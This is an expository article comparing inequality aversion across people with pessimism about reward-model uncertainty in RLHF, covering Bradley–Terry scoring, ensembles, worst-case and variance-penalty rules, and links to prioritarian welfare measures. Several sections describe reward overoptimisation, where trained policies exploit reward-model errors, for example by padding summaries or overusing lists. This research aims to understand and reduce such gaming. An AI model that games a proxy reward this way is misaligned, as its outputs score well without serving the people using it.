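# Inequality aversion across people versus pessimism about reward-model uncertainty

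## What are inequality aversion and pessimism about a reward model?

Inequality aversion is a preference for spreading a given total of well-being more evenly across people. Pessimism about a reward model means scoring an option below its average estimate because the estimate is uncertain. Philosophers and economists developed the idea of inequality aversion to judge how benefits are distributed among people. Pessimism about reward models comes from machine learning, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

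In RLHF, one answer often has several scores, and a designer needs a rule for combining them. Taking the lowest score can express either inequality aversion or pessimism. It protects whoever would do worst when each score belongs to a different person, and it guards against an overestimate when the scores are competing estimates of the same quantity.

### How human comparisons become a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF, which became widely known through ChatGPT, as now one part of post-training, the longer process that turns a raw text-predicting model into a usable assistant. RLHF starts with a person reading two responses to a prompt and picking the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, and it gives any response a numerical score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs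 the score.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response the person chose. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 when the rejected response leads by two points.

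The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, which matters for any claim that a person is badly off.

Next comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point:

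maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the policy, and π_ref is the model from which training started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this known result. A two-point reward advantage multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 7.4 when β is 1 and by about 2.7 when β is 2.

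Most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. They used it because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized strongly enough for its scores ends up producing responses that score well but are no better.

### Why one response can have several scores

People differ in what they want from an answer, and a single reward model does not show this. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the hypothetical case of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

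A designer can respond by fitting a separate reward model to each group of people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes doing this and then training a policy to maximise the expected reward of whichever group has the least. The objective is explicitly inspired by an ethical principle, the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the minimum utility of its members. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, treat this method as the state of the art for diverse preferences but find that it performs poorly when the lowest-scoring group is a minority.

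A response can also receive several scores without any difference between people. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings. They varied only the random seeds, which changed the starting values of each scoring layer and the order of the data. These differences alone can make the models score the same response differently. A set of reward models like this is an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, calls ensembles the predominant approach in RLHF, with the variance across members as the measure of uncertainty.

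Numbers such as 9, 9, 3 may be what three people would each get from a response, or three estimates of the same quantity.

### Not knowing and not agreeing

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from limited knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. Statisticians distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the right model. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way of separating the two. For example, suppose two equally plausible reward models give a 90% and a 50% chance that a person prefers a certain response. The average is 70%, and the variance of the person's yes-or-no choice is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.04 comes from the gap between the two models, and the other 0.17 is the randomness that the models themselves predict, averaged over the two. Further comparisons could rule out one of the models and remove the first part, but they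 wouldn't reduce the randomness that the remaining model predicts.

Pessimism is a response to epistemic uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues describe it as lowering the effective reward when the reward model is uncertain. A designer can subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the ensemble's scores, or use the lowest score, which is called worst-case optimisation.

Disagreement, by contrast, is a real difference between people's preferences, and it remains however much data anyone gathers. Asking another ten thousand students about the Pell Grant will sharpen the estimate of what each income group wants, but the groups will still want different things. Coste and colleagues also write of "disagreement" among reward models, but there it means that the models' outputs differ, not that people's preferences do.

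The two are hard to tell apart in the raw data. Coste and colleagues say that human annotators typically agree 60 to 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from careless or inconsistent judgements, and some comes from people wanting different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues group both under "hidden context", which is anything that affects a person's judgement but is not given to the reward model.

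*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures two spreads. It estimates the model's uncertainty from an ensemble of networks that predict an action's value, and variation among annotators from several human ratings of the same action. But it treats those ratings as noisy samples of one reward, and both spreads as signs that the reward may be wrong. So if a person rates an action low because it would hurt them, the method treats their rating as a source of uncertainty.

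### Three ways of weighing people

Theories of distribution start from a list of numbers, one for each person. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler describes the general framework, which converts each possible outcome into a list of well-being numbers comparable between people, then applies a rule to rank the lists.

A utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of people's well-being. A prioritarian rule first applies a function g to each person's well-being and then adds the results, so an outcome's value is g(w₁) + g(w₂) + …, where w₁ is the first person's well-being, and so on. The function must be strictly increasing, so that more well-being is always better, and strictly concave, which means its slope falls as well-being rises. A given benefit therefore counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Maximin ranks outcomes by the well-being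 of the worst-off person alone. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the prioritarian view to a wide philosophical audience in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent with one healthy child and one sick child can move to a city, where the sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) reproduces Parfit's numbers for the children's well-being: 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the sick one in the city, 25 and 9 in the suburb. Utilitarianism favours the suburb because total well-being is higher there (34 to 30), while maximin favours the city because the worse-off child does better there (10 to 9).

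Prioritarianism is a family of rules, and which option it favors here depends on how concave a function g one chooses. If g is the square root, the suburb still wins, 8 to about 7.63. If g(w) = −1/w, which is more concave, the city wins narrowly, −0.150 to −0.151.

Prioritarians all approve of transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one when the amount lost equals the amount gained, the gap between them narrows, and nobody else is affected. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. Utilitarians are indifferent to such a transfer because it leaves total well-being unchanged.

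Parfit distinguished aiming at equality from giving priority to the worse off. An egalitarian in this sense objects to the gap between people, while a prioritarian objects to how badly off someone is and would object just as much if nobody else were better off. These different reasons can lead to the same rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so a prioritarian formula counts as inequality-averse whatever its user's reasons.

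### Jensen's inequality

One mathematical fact about concave functions does a great deal of work in both fields. Jensen's inequality holds that for a concave function g, the function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. For two numbers a and b with equal weight,

g((a + b)/2) ≥ (g(a) + g(b))/2

If the function is again the square root and the two numbers are 16 and 4, their average is 10, and the square root of 10 is about 3.16. Their separate square roots are 4 and 2, which average 3. The difference of about 0.16 is the Jensen gap. The gap is zero when the two numbers are equal, and if the function is strictly concave, it is positive whenever they differ.

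The weights in the average may be population shares or probabilities. A prioritarian applies the mathematical inequality across people, and the gap is then a loss due to inequality among them. Hahami and colleagues apply it across the possible values of an uncertain reward to show that their pessimistic score never exceeds the mean.

The square root also shows why the lack of a meaningful zero matters. If two people get 16 and 4, the roots sum to 6, the same as if each gets 9, so the rule ranks the two outcomes equally. Adding 9 to every number would change no prediction in a Bradley–Terry model, but it changes this ranking. The pairs become 25 and 13, and 18 and 18, and their roots sum to about 8.61 and 8.49, so the rule now ranks the unequal pair higher. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) accordingly lists a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero, among the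 things a prioritarian must specify when using the standard "Atkinson" form, the family of power functions that includes the square root.

### Ann, Bob and two reward models

A small example can illustrate both problems. A system chooses a response that will affect both Ann and Bob. Two candidate reward models estimate how good each possible response would be for each person. One of the models is right, and both are equally likely to be the right one.

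The example needs scores with properties that comparisons alone don't provide and ordinary reward models don't guarantee, so it assumes them. A score of 5 means the same thing for Ann and Bob and under either model, a one-point difference is worth the same anywhere on the scale, and zero means the response does the person no good.

The system has four responses to choose from:

| Option | Ann, model 1 | Bob, model 1 | Ann, model 2 | Bob, model 2 |
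|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Option A is unequal and certain. Ann gets 9 and Bob gets 3 under both models, so further research would not help Bob. Option B is equal and uncertain. Ann and Bob each get 9 under one model and 3 under the other. Option C is unequal and uncertain. One person gets 9 and the other gets 3, but who gets 9 depends on which model is right. The pair's total in C is 12 under either model, while in B it could be 18 or 6.

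Options A, B and C each contain two nines and two threes, so each averages 6. They differ only in which person and model each number belongs to. Option D averages 5, so a system that maximised the average would never pick it.

There are still reasons to pick D. Compared with A, it raises Bob from 3 to 5 but leaves Ann with less. Compared with B, it is equally fair to the two of them and removes the risk that both end up with 3. Compared with C, it somewhat reduces both inequality and risk. A system that chooses D could therefore be averse to inequality, pessimistic about its reward model, or both.

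## How does pessimism about a reward model work, and does it help?

A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them, and it finds more of these as training continues.

Suppose two responses are each worth 6, and a reward model independently scores each one 9 or 3 with equal probability. The scores are right on average, but if a system picks the response with the higher score, that score will be 9 three times out of four. The chosen response's score therefore averages 7.5, while the response is still worth 6. With ten such responses, the highest score is 9 in all but one case in 1,024.

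The system loses nothing here because the responses are equally good, but it does lose if a bad response also has the noisiest score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) simulated such a case with three options and 1,000 sets of noisy scores. Policies that ignored the noise did worse than a random choice among the options 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for policies that allowed for it.

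RLHF researchers call this failure overoptimisation. As training goes on, the reward model's scores keep rising, but the true quality of the responses rises for a while and then often falls.

### Three rules for an ensemble

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need a true reward to compare with, and asking people about every response would cost too much. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labels the comparisons used to train smaller "proxy" reward models, and it later scores the policy that was optimised against those proxies. In 2023 Coste and colleagues used this design to test three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R_k of an ensemble:

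- the mean, (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- the worst case, min(R₁, …, R_k)
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

One model that badly overrates a response can still raise the mean score. The worst-case rule protects against this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

The table applies the rules to Ann and Bob. To leave out inequality, it first averages their scores under each model and then combines the models, with λ = 0.5.

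| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both cautious rules move B below D. They leave A and C at 6 because the models give the same estimate of the total good each of those two options does.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies, each with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses (up to 12,500 here) and the system returns the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, instead changes the policy in many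 small steps.

With best-of-n, the worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final performance. The spread of the ensemble's scores helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the spread grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean score, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Maximising the mean had moved the policy towards responses to which the models gave very different scores.

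### Errors that every model shares

If all five reward models score a response 8 but its true value is 3, the mean and minimum are both 8 and the variance is zero, so no rule for combining the scores can correct the error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors in reward models trained on real annotations rather than a gold model's labels. For each task and model size, they pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which produced 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on familiar data. For summarising Reddit posts, those of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

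Ensembles also helped with summarization. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons. Those chosen by an ensemble won 87.3% when its members shared their pretraining and 90% when they did not.

Both ensembles in that comparison used the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules for combining the models' scores, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the summarising task. Coste and colleagues' results with clean labels are consistent with this, since all three of their rules beat a single model. Much of the benefit of an ensemble seems to come from averaging out errors, which doesn't require pessimism.

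Taking the minimum also has a technical weakness because reward scores have no natural zero. One model may score every response ten points lower than another, even if both rank every pair of responses the same way. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model, and the other would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

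Even Eisenstein and colleagues' most diverse ensembles failed in several ways. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and omitted numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. They attribute this to training carrying the policy far from the data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

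Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less accurate a reward model is on responses unlike its training data. They called a response unsupported if it contained a word choice that had essentially no probability under that data. Their proxy model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, where random guessing would give 50%. Policies trained against ensembles of four reward models still overoptimised, whether the ensemble used the worst case or the variance penalty.

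Dai and colleagues' own method is also pessimistic, but it responds to distance from the data rather than to a spread of scores. It assigns the lowest possible value to word choices the data doesn't support and leaves the other values unchanged. The gold score kept rising throughout training with this method. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model is more consistent than human judges, so the result may not fully carry over to them.

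### An adversary who pays for changing the odds

Taking a minimum and subtracting a variance look like unrelated devices. In June 2026 Hahami and colleagues derived both from one formula. They begin with a probability distribution p over the reward of a response. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay for the change. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

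minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q, and β is the price of moving away from p. The solution takes four steps.

1. KL(Q ‖ p) is the average, under Q, of log(Q(r)/p(r)). The whole total is therefore β times the average, under Q, of log(Q(r) / (p(r) · exp(−r/β))).
2. The expression p(r) · exp(−r/β) does not sum to 1, so it is not a probability distribution. It sums to C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Dividing by C gives a proper distribution, Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C, which is p tilted towards low rewards.
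3. Putting C · Q\*(r) into the first step turns the total into β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log C.
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q\*, which leaves

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Option B scores 9 under one model and 3 under the other. With β = 3, the adversary shifts the odds from 50–50 to about 12–88 against the favourable model, which lowers the average reward from 6 to about 3.72. The penalty for the shift adds about 0.98, so the effective reward is about 4.70.

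If β is very large, any change of odds is too expensive and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become almost free. The adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula becomes the worst-case rule. If the scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly

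μ − σ²/(2β)

This is Coste and colleagues' variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation, which works well if β is large and badly if β is small. Option B has a mean of 6 and a variance of 9:

| β | Exact effective reward of B | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.56 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 4.70 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 3.69 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.35 | −3.00 |

In the last two rows, the variance rule gives B a value below 3, although neither model scores it below 3. A Gaussian distribution has no lowest value, so one with mean 6 and variance 9 gives some probability to scores of 0 or −5, which the ensemble doesn't contain. An adversary that incurs only a small penalty for shifting probability can move weight to those scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value below their minimum.

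The variance rule can also lower a response's combined score when one model rates it higher. If five models all give a response 6, its combined score is 6. If one of them instead gives it 16, the mean rises to 8, but the variance rises from 0 to 16, so with λ at 0.5 the combined score drops to 0. Under the exact formula, raising any model's score never lowers the combined score.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles. Five scores give little information about the shape of a distribution, and even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The formula also does not determine how pessimistic to be. They use the same β for the adversary and the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, but only for simplicity, and they note that the two values can differ.

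### One worst model for the whole policy

The rules so far take the worst case separately for each response. A designer can instead use the single reward model under which the whole policy scores lowest. Suppose another option reverses option B's scores, with 3 under model 1 and 9 under model 2. Each option's minimum is 3, so a policy that chooses each half the time also scores 3 when the worst case is taken per response. But that policy averages 6 under either model, so it scores 6 when a single worst model is used for the whole policy.

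*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea and proves that it is less conservative than a penalty on each response. The method needs only one trained reward model. It defines a range of reward functions around that model, which may differ more from it on responses unlike those in its training data. It trains the policy to do well, relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, under the least favourable of these functions.

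GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies. On Reddit summaries, the method beat ordinary PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost 18%. It won 67% and lost 30% against a method that used the same uncertainty estimates to penalize each response individually. The reference answers account for some of its advantage over PPO, because when PPO had them as well, the method won 55% and lost 39%.

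Pessimism can also work without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons, and it also overoptimises. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate subsets and trained one policy on each. Apart from a correction for each prompt, they then gave each response the lowest probability any of the policies assigned it and rescaled the results to sum to 1.

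Taking each response's lowest probability across the policies, then rescaling, favours responses on which the policies agree. Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging would make the middle response the least likely, at 0.3. The minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

Under ordinary DPO, the trained model's win rate against its starting point rose for a few passes through the data and then fell. Under the pessimistic version, with two or three policies depending on the model, it rose and then levelled off. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way reached a win rate of 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic variants of DPO. A Mistral model reached 87.2%, compared with 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding more policies lowered performance for two of the models,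 because each policy then learns from less data. Barla and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and responses, that their method needs good data only about the responses a good policy would give.

Banerjee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what pessimism does to the spread of results. They trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and trained ten separate scoring layers on top with the same data and settings. The ten scores for a typical response had a standard deviation of about 2 points (a variance of about 4). A 2-point lead turns an even choice into a strong preference. The gap between good and bad responses also varied across the ten models, so they differed by more than a constant. Separately pretrained models would probably differ more, since these ten shared everything but the last layer.

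They then multiplied the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its score, so the policy moved less where the scores were uncertain. For each of seven pairings of a starting model with a source of rewards, they trained 80 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO. With GPT-2 and the ten-member ensemble, the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. The share fell in all seven pairings, and the average reward did not change significantly in any of them.

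Two things complicate this result. In six of the pairings, the "uncertainty" was another language model's guess at how widely readers would disagree about a text's aesthetic value, so it reflected differences between people rather than ignorance about a reward. Also, multiplying by a variance above 1 strengthens the penalty overall, so some of the steadiness may come from policies staying closer to where they started.

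### Three reasons to lower a score

A designer might lower an uncertain score to correct for selection, or because they are averse to risk or ambiguity. Correcting for selection is part of estimating the score well. Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are attitudes, and two people with the same evidence can reasonably differ in them.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the selection problem the "optimizer's curse". Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about options of that kind.

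Suppose the true worth of responses averages 5, with a variance of 4. Response X scores 9, with an error variance of 4, and response Y scores 8, with an error variance of 1. If true worth and errors are Gaussian, X's score gets a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and the average of 5 gets the rest, so X's expected worth is 7. Y's score gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so its expected worth is 7.4. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should therefore choose Y, whose score is lower but more reliable.

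This correction can also raise a score. A response that scored 1 with an error variance of 4 would rise to 3, whereas a pessimistic penalty would lower it below 1. After the correction, a risk-neutral Bayesian has no reason to lower the score. In the example of Ann and Bob, the two models are equally likely to be right, so the average of 6 for option B is already the Bayesian estimate.

A risk-neutral designer would want most of the experimental gains, because Coste and colleagues and Barla and colleagues measured average quality or win rates. When a cautious rule improves the average, it is working at least partly as a rough correction for overestimates. Banerjee and colleagues found less spread with no significant change in the average, which is valuable mainly to someone who dislikes risk.

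A risk-averse person accepts the odds but prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average. Such a person might value a reward r at −exp(−r/β). The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person considers just as good. Here it is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], the same formula as in the adversary's problem. With β at 3, option B is worth a sure 4.70 to this person. Prioritarians use concave functions in much the same way across people. Uncertainty itself doesn't require risk aversion. Hahami and colleagues also derive a mirror-image formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], under which uncertainty raises an option's value and B is worth 7.30.

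Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced a standard model of it, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions instead of one, and values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set. If the chance that model 1 is right could be anything from 30% to 70%, option B is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8. Widening the range to 0% to 100% lowers B's value to 3, the same as under the worst-case rule. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a set of reward functions.

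The formula −β log E[exp(−r/β)] can therefore describe either someone who trusts the 50–50 odds and dislikes risk, or someone who is neutral about risk and doubts the odds. If both knew that a coin toss paying 9 or 3 was fair, the risk-averse person would still value it at 4.70, while the risk-neutral person would value it at 6.

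## Why do the two attitudes share the same formulas?

Suppose Ann gets 9 and Bob gets 3, and both numbers are certain. The average in −β log E[exp(−r/β)] can run over these two people instead of over two reward models. With β still at 3, the result is again 4.70. For a risk-averse designer, 4.70 was the sure reward that was just as good as a gamble between 9 and 3. Across people, giving Ann and Bob 4.70 each would be just as good as giving her 9 and him 3. Economists call this equal level the equally distributed equivalent.

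Other rules carry over in the same way:

| Formula for scores x₁, …, xₙ | Across reward models | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Worst-case optimisation | Maximin |
| −β log mean(exp(−x/β)) | Entropic reward | Kolm–Pollak equivalent |
| (mean(x^(1−γ)))^(1/(1−γ)) | Certainty equivalent under constant relative risk aversion | Atkinson's equivalent |

Hahami and colleagues derived the entropic reward, the pessimistic score, from an adversary. It is named after the "entropic risk measure" of mathematical finance. The Kolm–Pollak equivalent, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, is usually written as −(1/α) log mean(exp(−αu)), where u is a person's well-being and α is the strength of inequality aversion. Setting α = 1/β gives the formula in the table.

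In the third formula, γ sets the strength of the aversion. Someone with constant relative risk aversion would give up the same percentage of their wealth to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, whether rich or poor. For scores of 9 and 3, the equivalent is 6 when γ is 0, about 5.20 when γ is 1 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean), and 4.5 when γ is 2. It approaches 3 as γ grows.

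Adding 9 to every score raises the Kolm–Pollak equivalent by exactly 9, so it can't change a ranking. The same change can reverse a ranking under Atkinson's equivalent, as it did with the square-root rule (the case γ = 0.5). The Kolm–Pollak form therefore suits scores from a Bradley–Terry model better, because the model doesn't fix their zero point. But adding 9 to Bob's scores alone would still change who counts as worse off, and doubling every score would have the same effect on the ranking as changing β by a factor of two.

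### From risk to inequality

Anthony Atkinson made the parallel between inequality and risk explicit in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970). The same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* carried an article by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on when one gamble is riskier than another. As Gajdos and Weymark explain in *Introduction to inequality and risk* (2012), both articles evaluate a distribution by applying a function U to each value and averaging the results. A concave U means risk aversion when the values are possible outcomes for one person, and inequality aversion when they are different people's incomes.

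The equivalence also covers which distributions count as more spread out. Rothschild and Stiglitz studied mean-preserving spreads, which move probability from the middle of a distribution to its ends without changing the average. In an income distribution, undoing such a spread means transferring money from richer people to poorer ones. If two distributions have the same average, every risk-averse person finds one at least as good as the other exactly when every inequality-averse planner does.

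*Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) traces both Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent and his choice of function to this parallel. He wanted a measure of inequality that stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same percentage, which corresponds to constant relative risk aversion and requires a power function. His index is 1 minus the ratio of the equivalent to the average. For Ann and Bob with γ at 2, it is 1 − 4.5/6, or 25%, so a planner with that degree of aversion would give up to a quarter of the total to have the rest shared equally.

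Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969. Atkinson learned of them only after the journal had accepted his own article.

### One average over every person and model

A system with several people and several reward models to consider has two sets of scores to combine. If it uses the same concave function for both, it can combine them in a single step.

Let φ be a strictly increasing, concave function. A generalised mean applies φ to each score, averages the results and then applies the inverse of φ. The second and third formulas in the table are both generalised means. Person i's score under model m is x_im, the weight on person i is w_i, and the probability of model m is p_m. The weights and the probabilities each sum to 1.

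1. Combine the models for each person: e_i = φ⁻¹(Σ_m p_m φ(x_im)).
2. Combine the people: V = φ⁻¹(Σ_i w_i φ(e_i)).
3. Applying φ to e_i undoes the φ⁻¹ in the first step, so φ(e_i) = Σ_m p_m φ(x_im). Substituting this into the second step gives V = φ⁻¹(Σ_i Σ_m w_i p_m φ(x_im)).

The last expression is a single generalised mean over every person-and-model cell, each weighted by w_i p_m. Combining the people first and then the models gives the same expression. With equal weights, the result doesn't depend on which person or model each number belongs to.

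Take φ(u) = −1/u, which corresponds to γ = 2. For Ann in option B, the average of −1/9 and −1/3 is −2/9, and undoing φ gives 4.5. The four options come out as follows:

| Option | Ann, models combined | Bob, models combined | Both people combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unequal, certain) | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B (equal, uncertain) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C (unequal, uncertain) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| D (equal, certain) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

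The system picks D. Its designer might have installed this rule to protect whoever is worse off or to guard against a faulty reward model, and we can't tell which from the choice of D.

The designer who worried only about faulty models also gets a system that prefers D to A, although nothing in A is uncertain. If the designer worried only about inequality, the system still prefers D to B, although Ann and Bob always get the same in B. A milder function wouldn't help, because setting γ to 1 gives A, B and C the same value of about 5.20 and ranks D below all three. To separate A from B, the designer needs a different function for people than for models, so that the cancellation in the third step fails.

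A minimum, however, has no strength to adjust, so two minima always merge into one. If a system takes the lowest score across models for each person, and then the lowest of those across people, it gets the lowest number in the whole table, which is 3 for A, B and C, and 5 for D. With twenty people and five models, one number in a hundred decides the result. That number may be the lowest because the person would fare badly or because the model has made a mistake.

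### The adversary's odds as welfare weights

For option B, the imaginary adversary shifted the odds from 50–50 to about 12–88 against the favourable model. With people in place of models, the same calculation gives a weight of 12% to Ann, who has 9, and 88% to Bob, who has 3. These welfare weights measure how much a small benefit to each person counts. Raising Bob from 3 to 3.1 adds about 0.088 to the Kolm–Pollak equivalent, while raising Ann from 9 to 9.1 adds about 0.012, so a small benefit to Bob counts about 7.4 times as much as the same benefit to Ann.

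Another kind of adversary can change the weights without penalty, but each weight is capped. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) writes out this version for conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst outcomes up to a chosen share. With ten scores and a share of 20%, no weight may exceed one half, so the adversary puts half on each of the two worst. CVaR is then the average of the two lowest estimates if the scores come from ten reward models, or the average well-being of the two worst-off people if they belong to ten people. A share of 100% gives the ordinary mean, and a share of 10% gives the minimum.

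Many other rules can also be read both ways. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, sort people's outcomes from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum. They prove that any convex inequality measure satisfying a standard list of axioms equals the largest such sum over some set of weights. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* treats inequality and uncertainty together using "min-of-means" functions, which take the lowest weighted average over a set of weightings. Gilboa and Schmeidler's model of ambiguity aversion has the same form, with probabilities as the weights.

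In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) used axioms to connect fairness to finance. They proposed seven axioms for combining a classifier's average losses for different groups into one number. The classifier might, for example, predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Loss measures error, so the worst-off group has the highest loss. One axiom requires the combined loss to exceed the average loss whenever the groups' losses differ. Another requires it to depend only on the distribution of losses, not on which group has which loss. Every rule that satisfies all seven axioms is also a "coherent" risk measure, a class that finance researchers defined in 1999.

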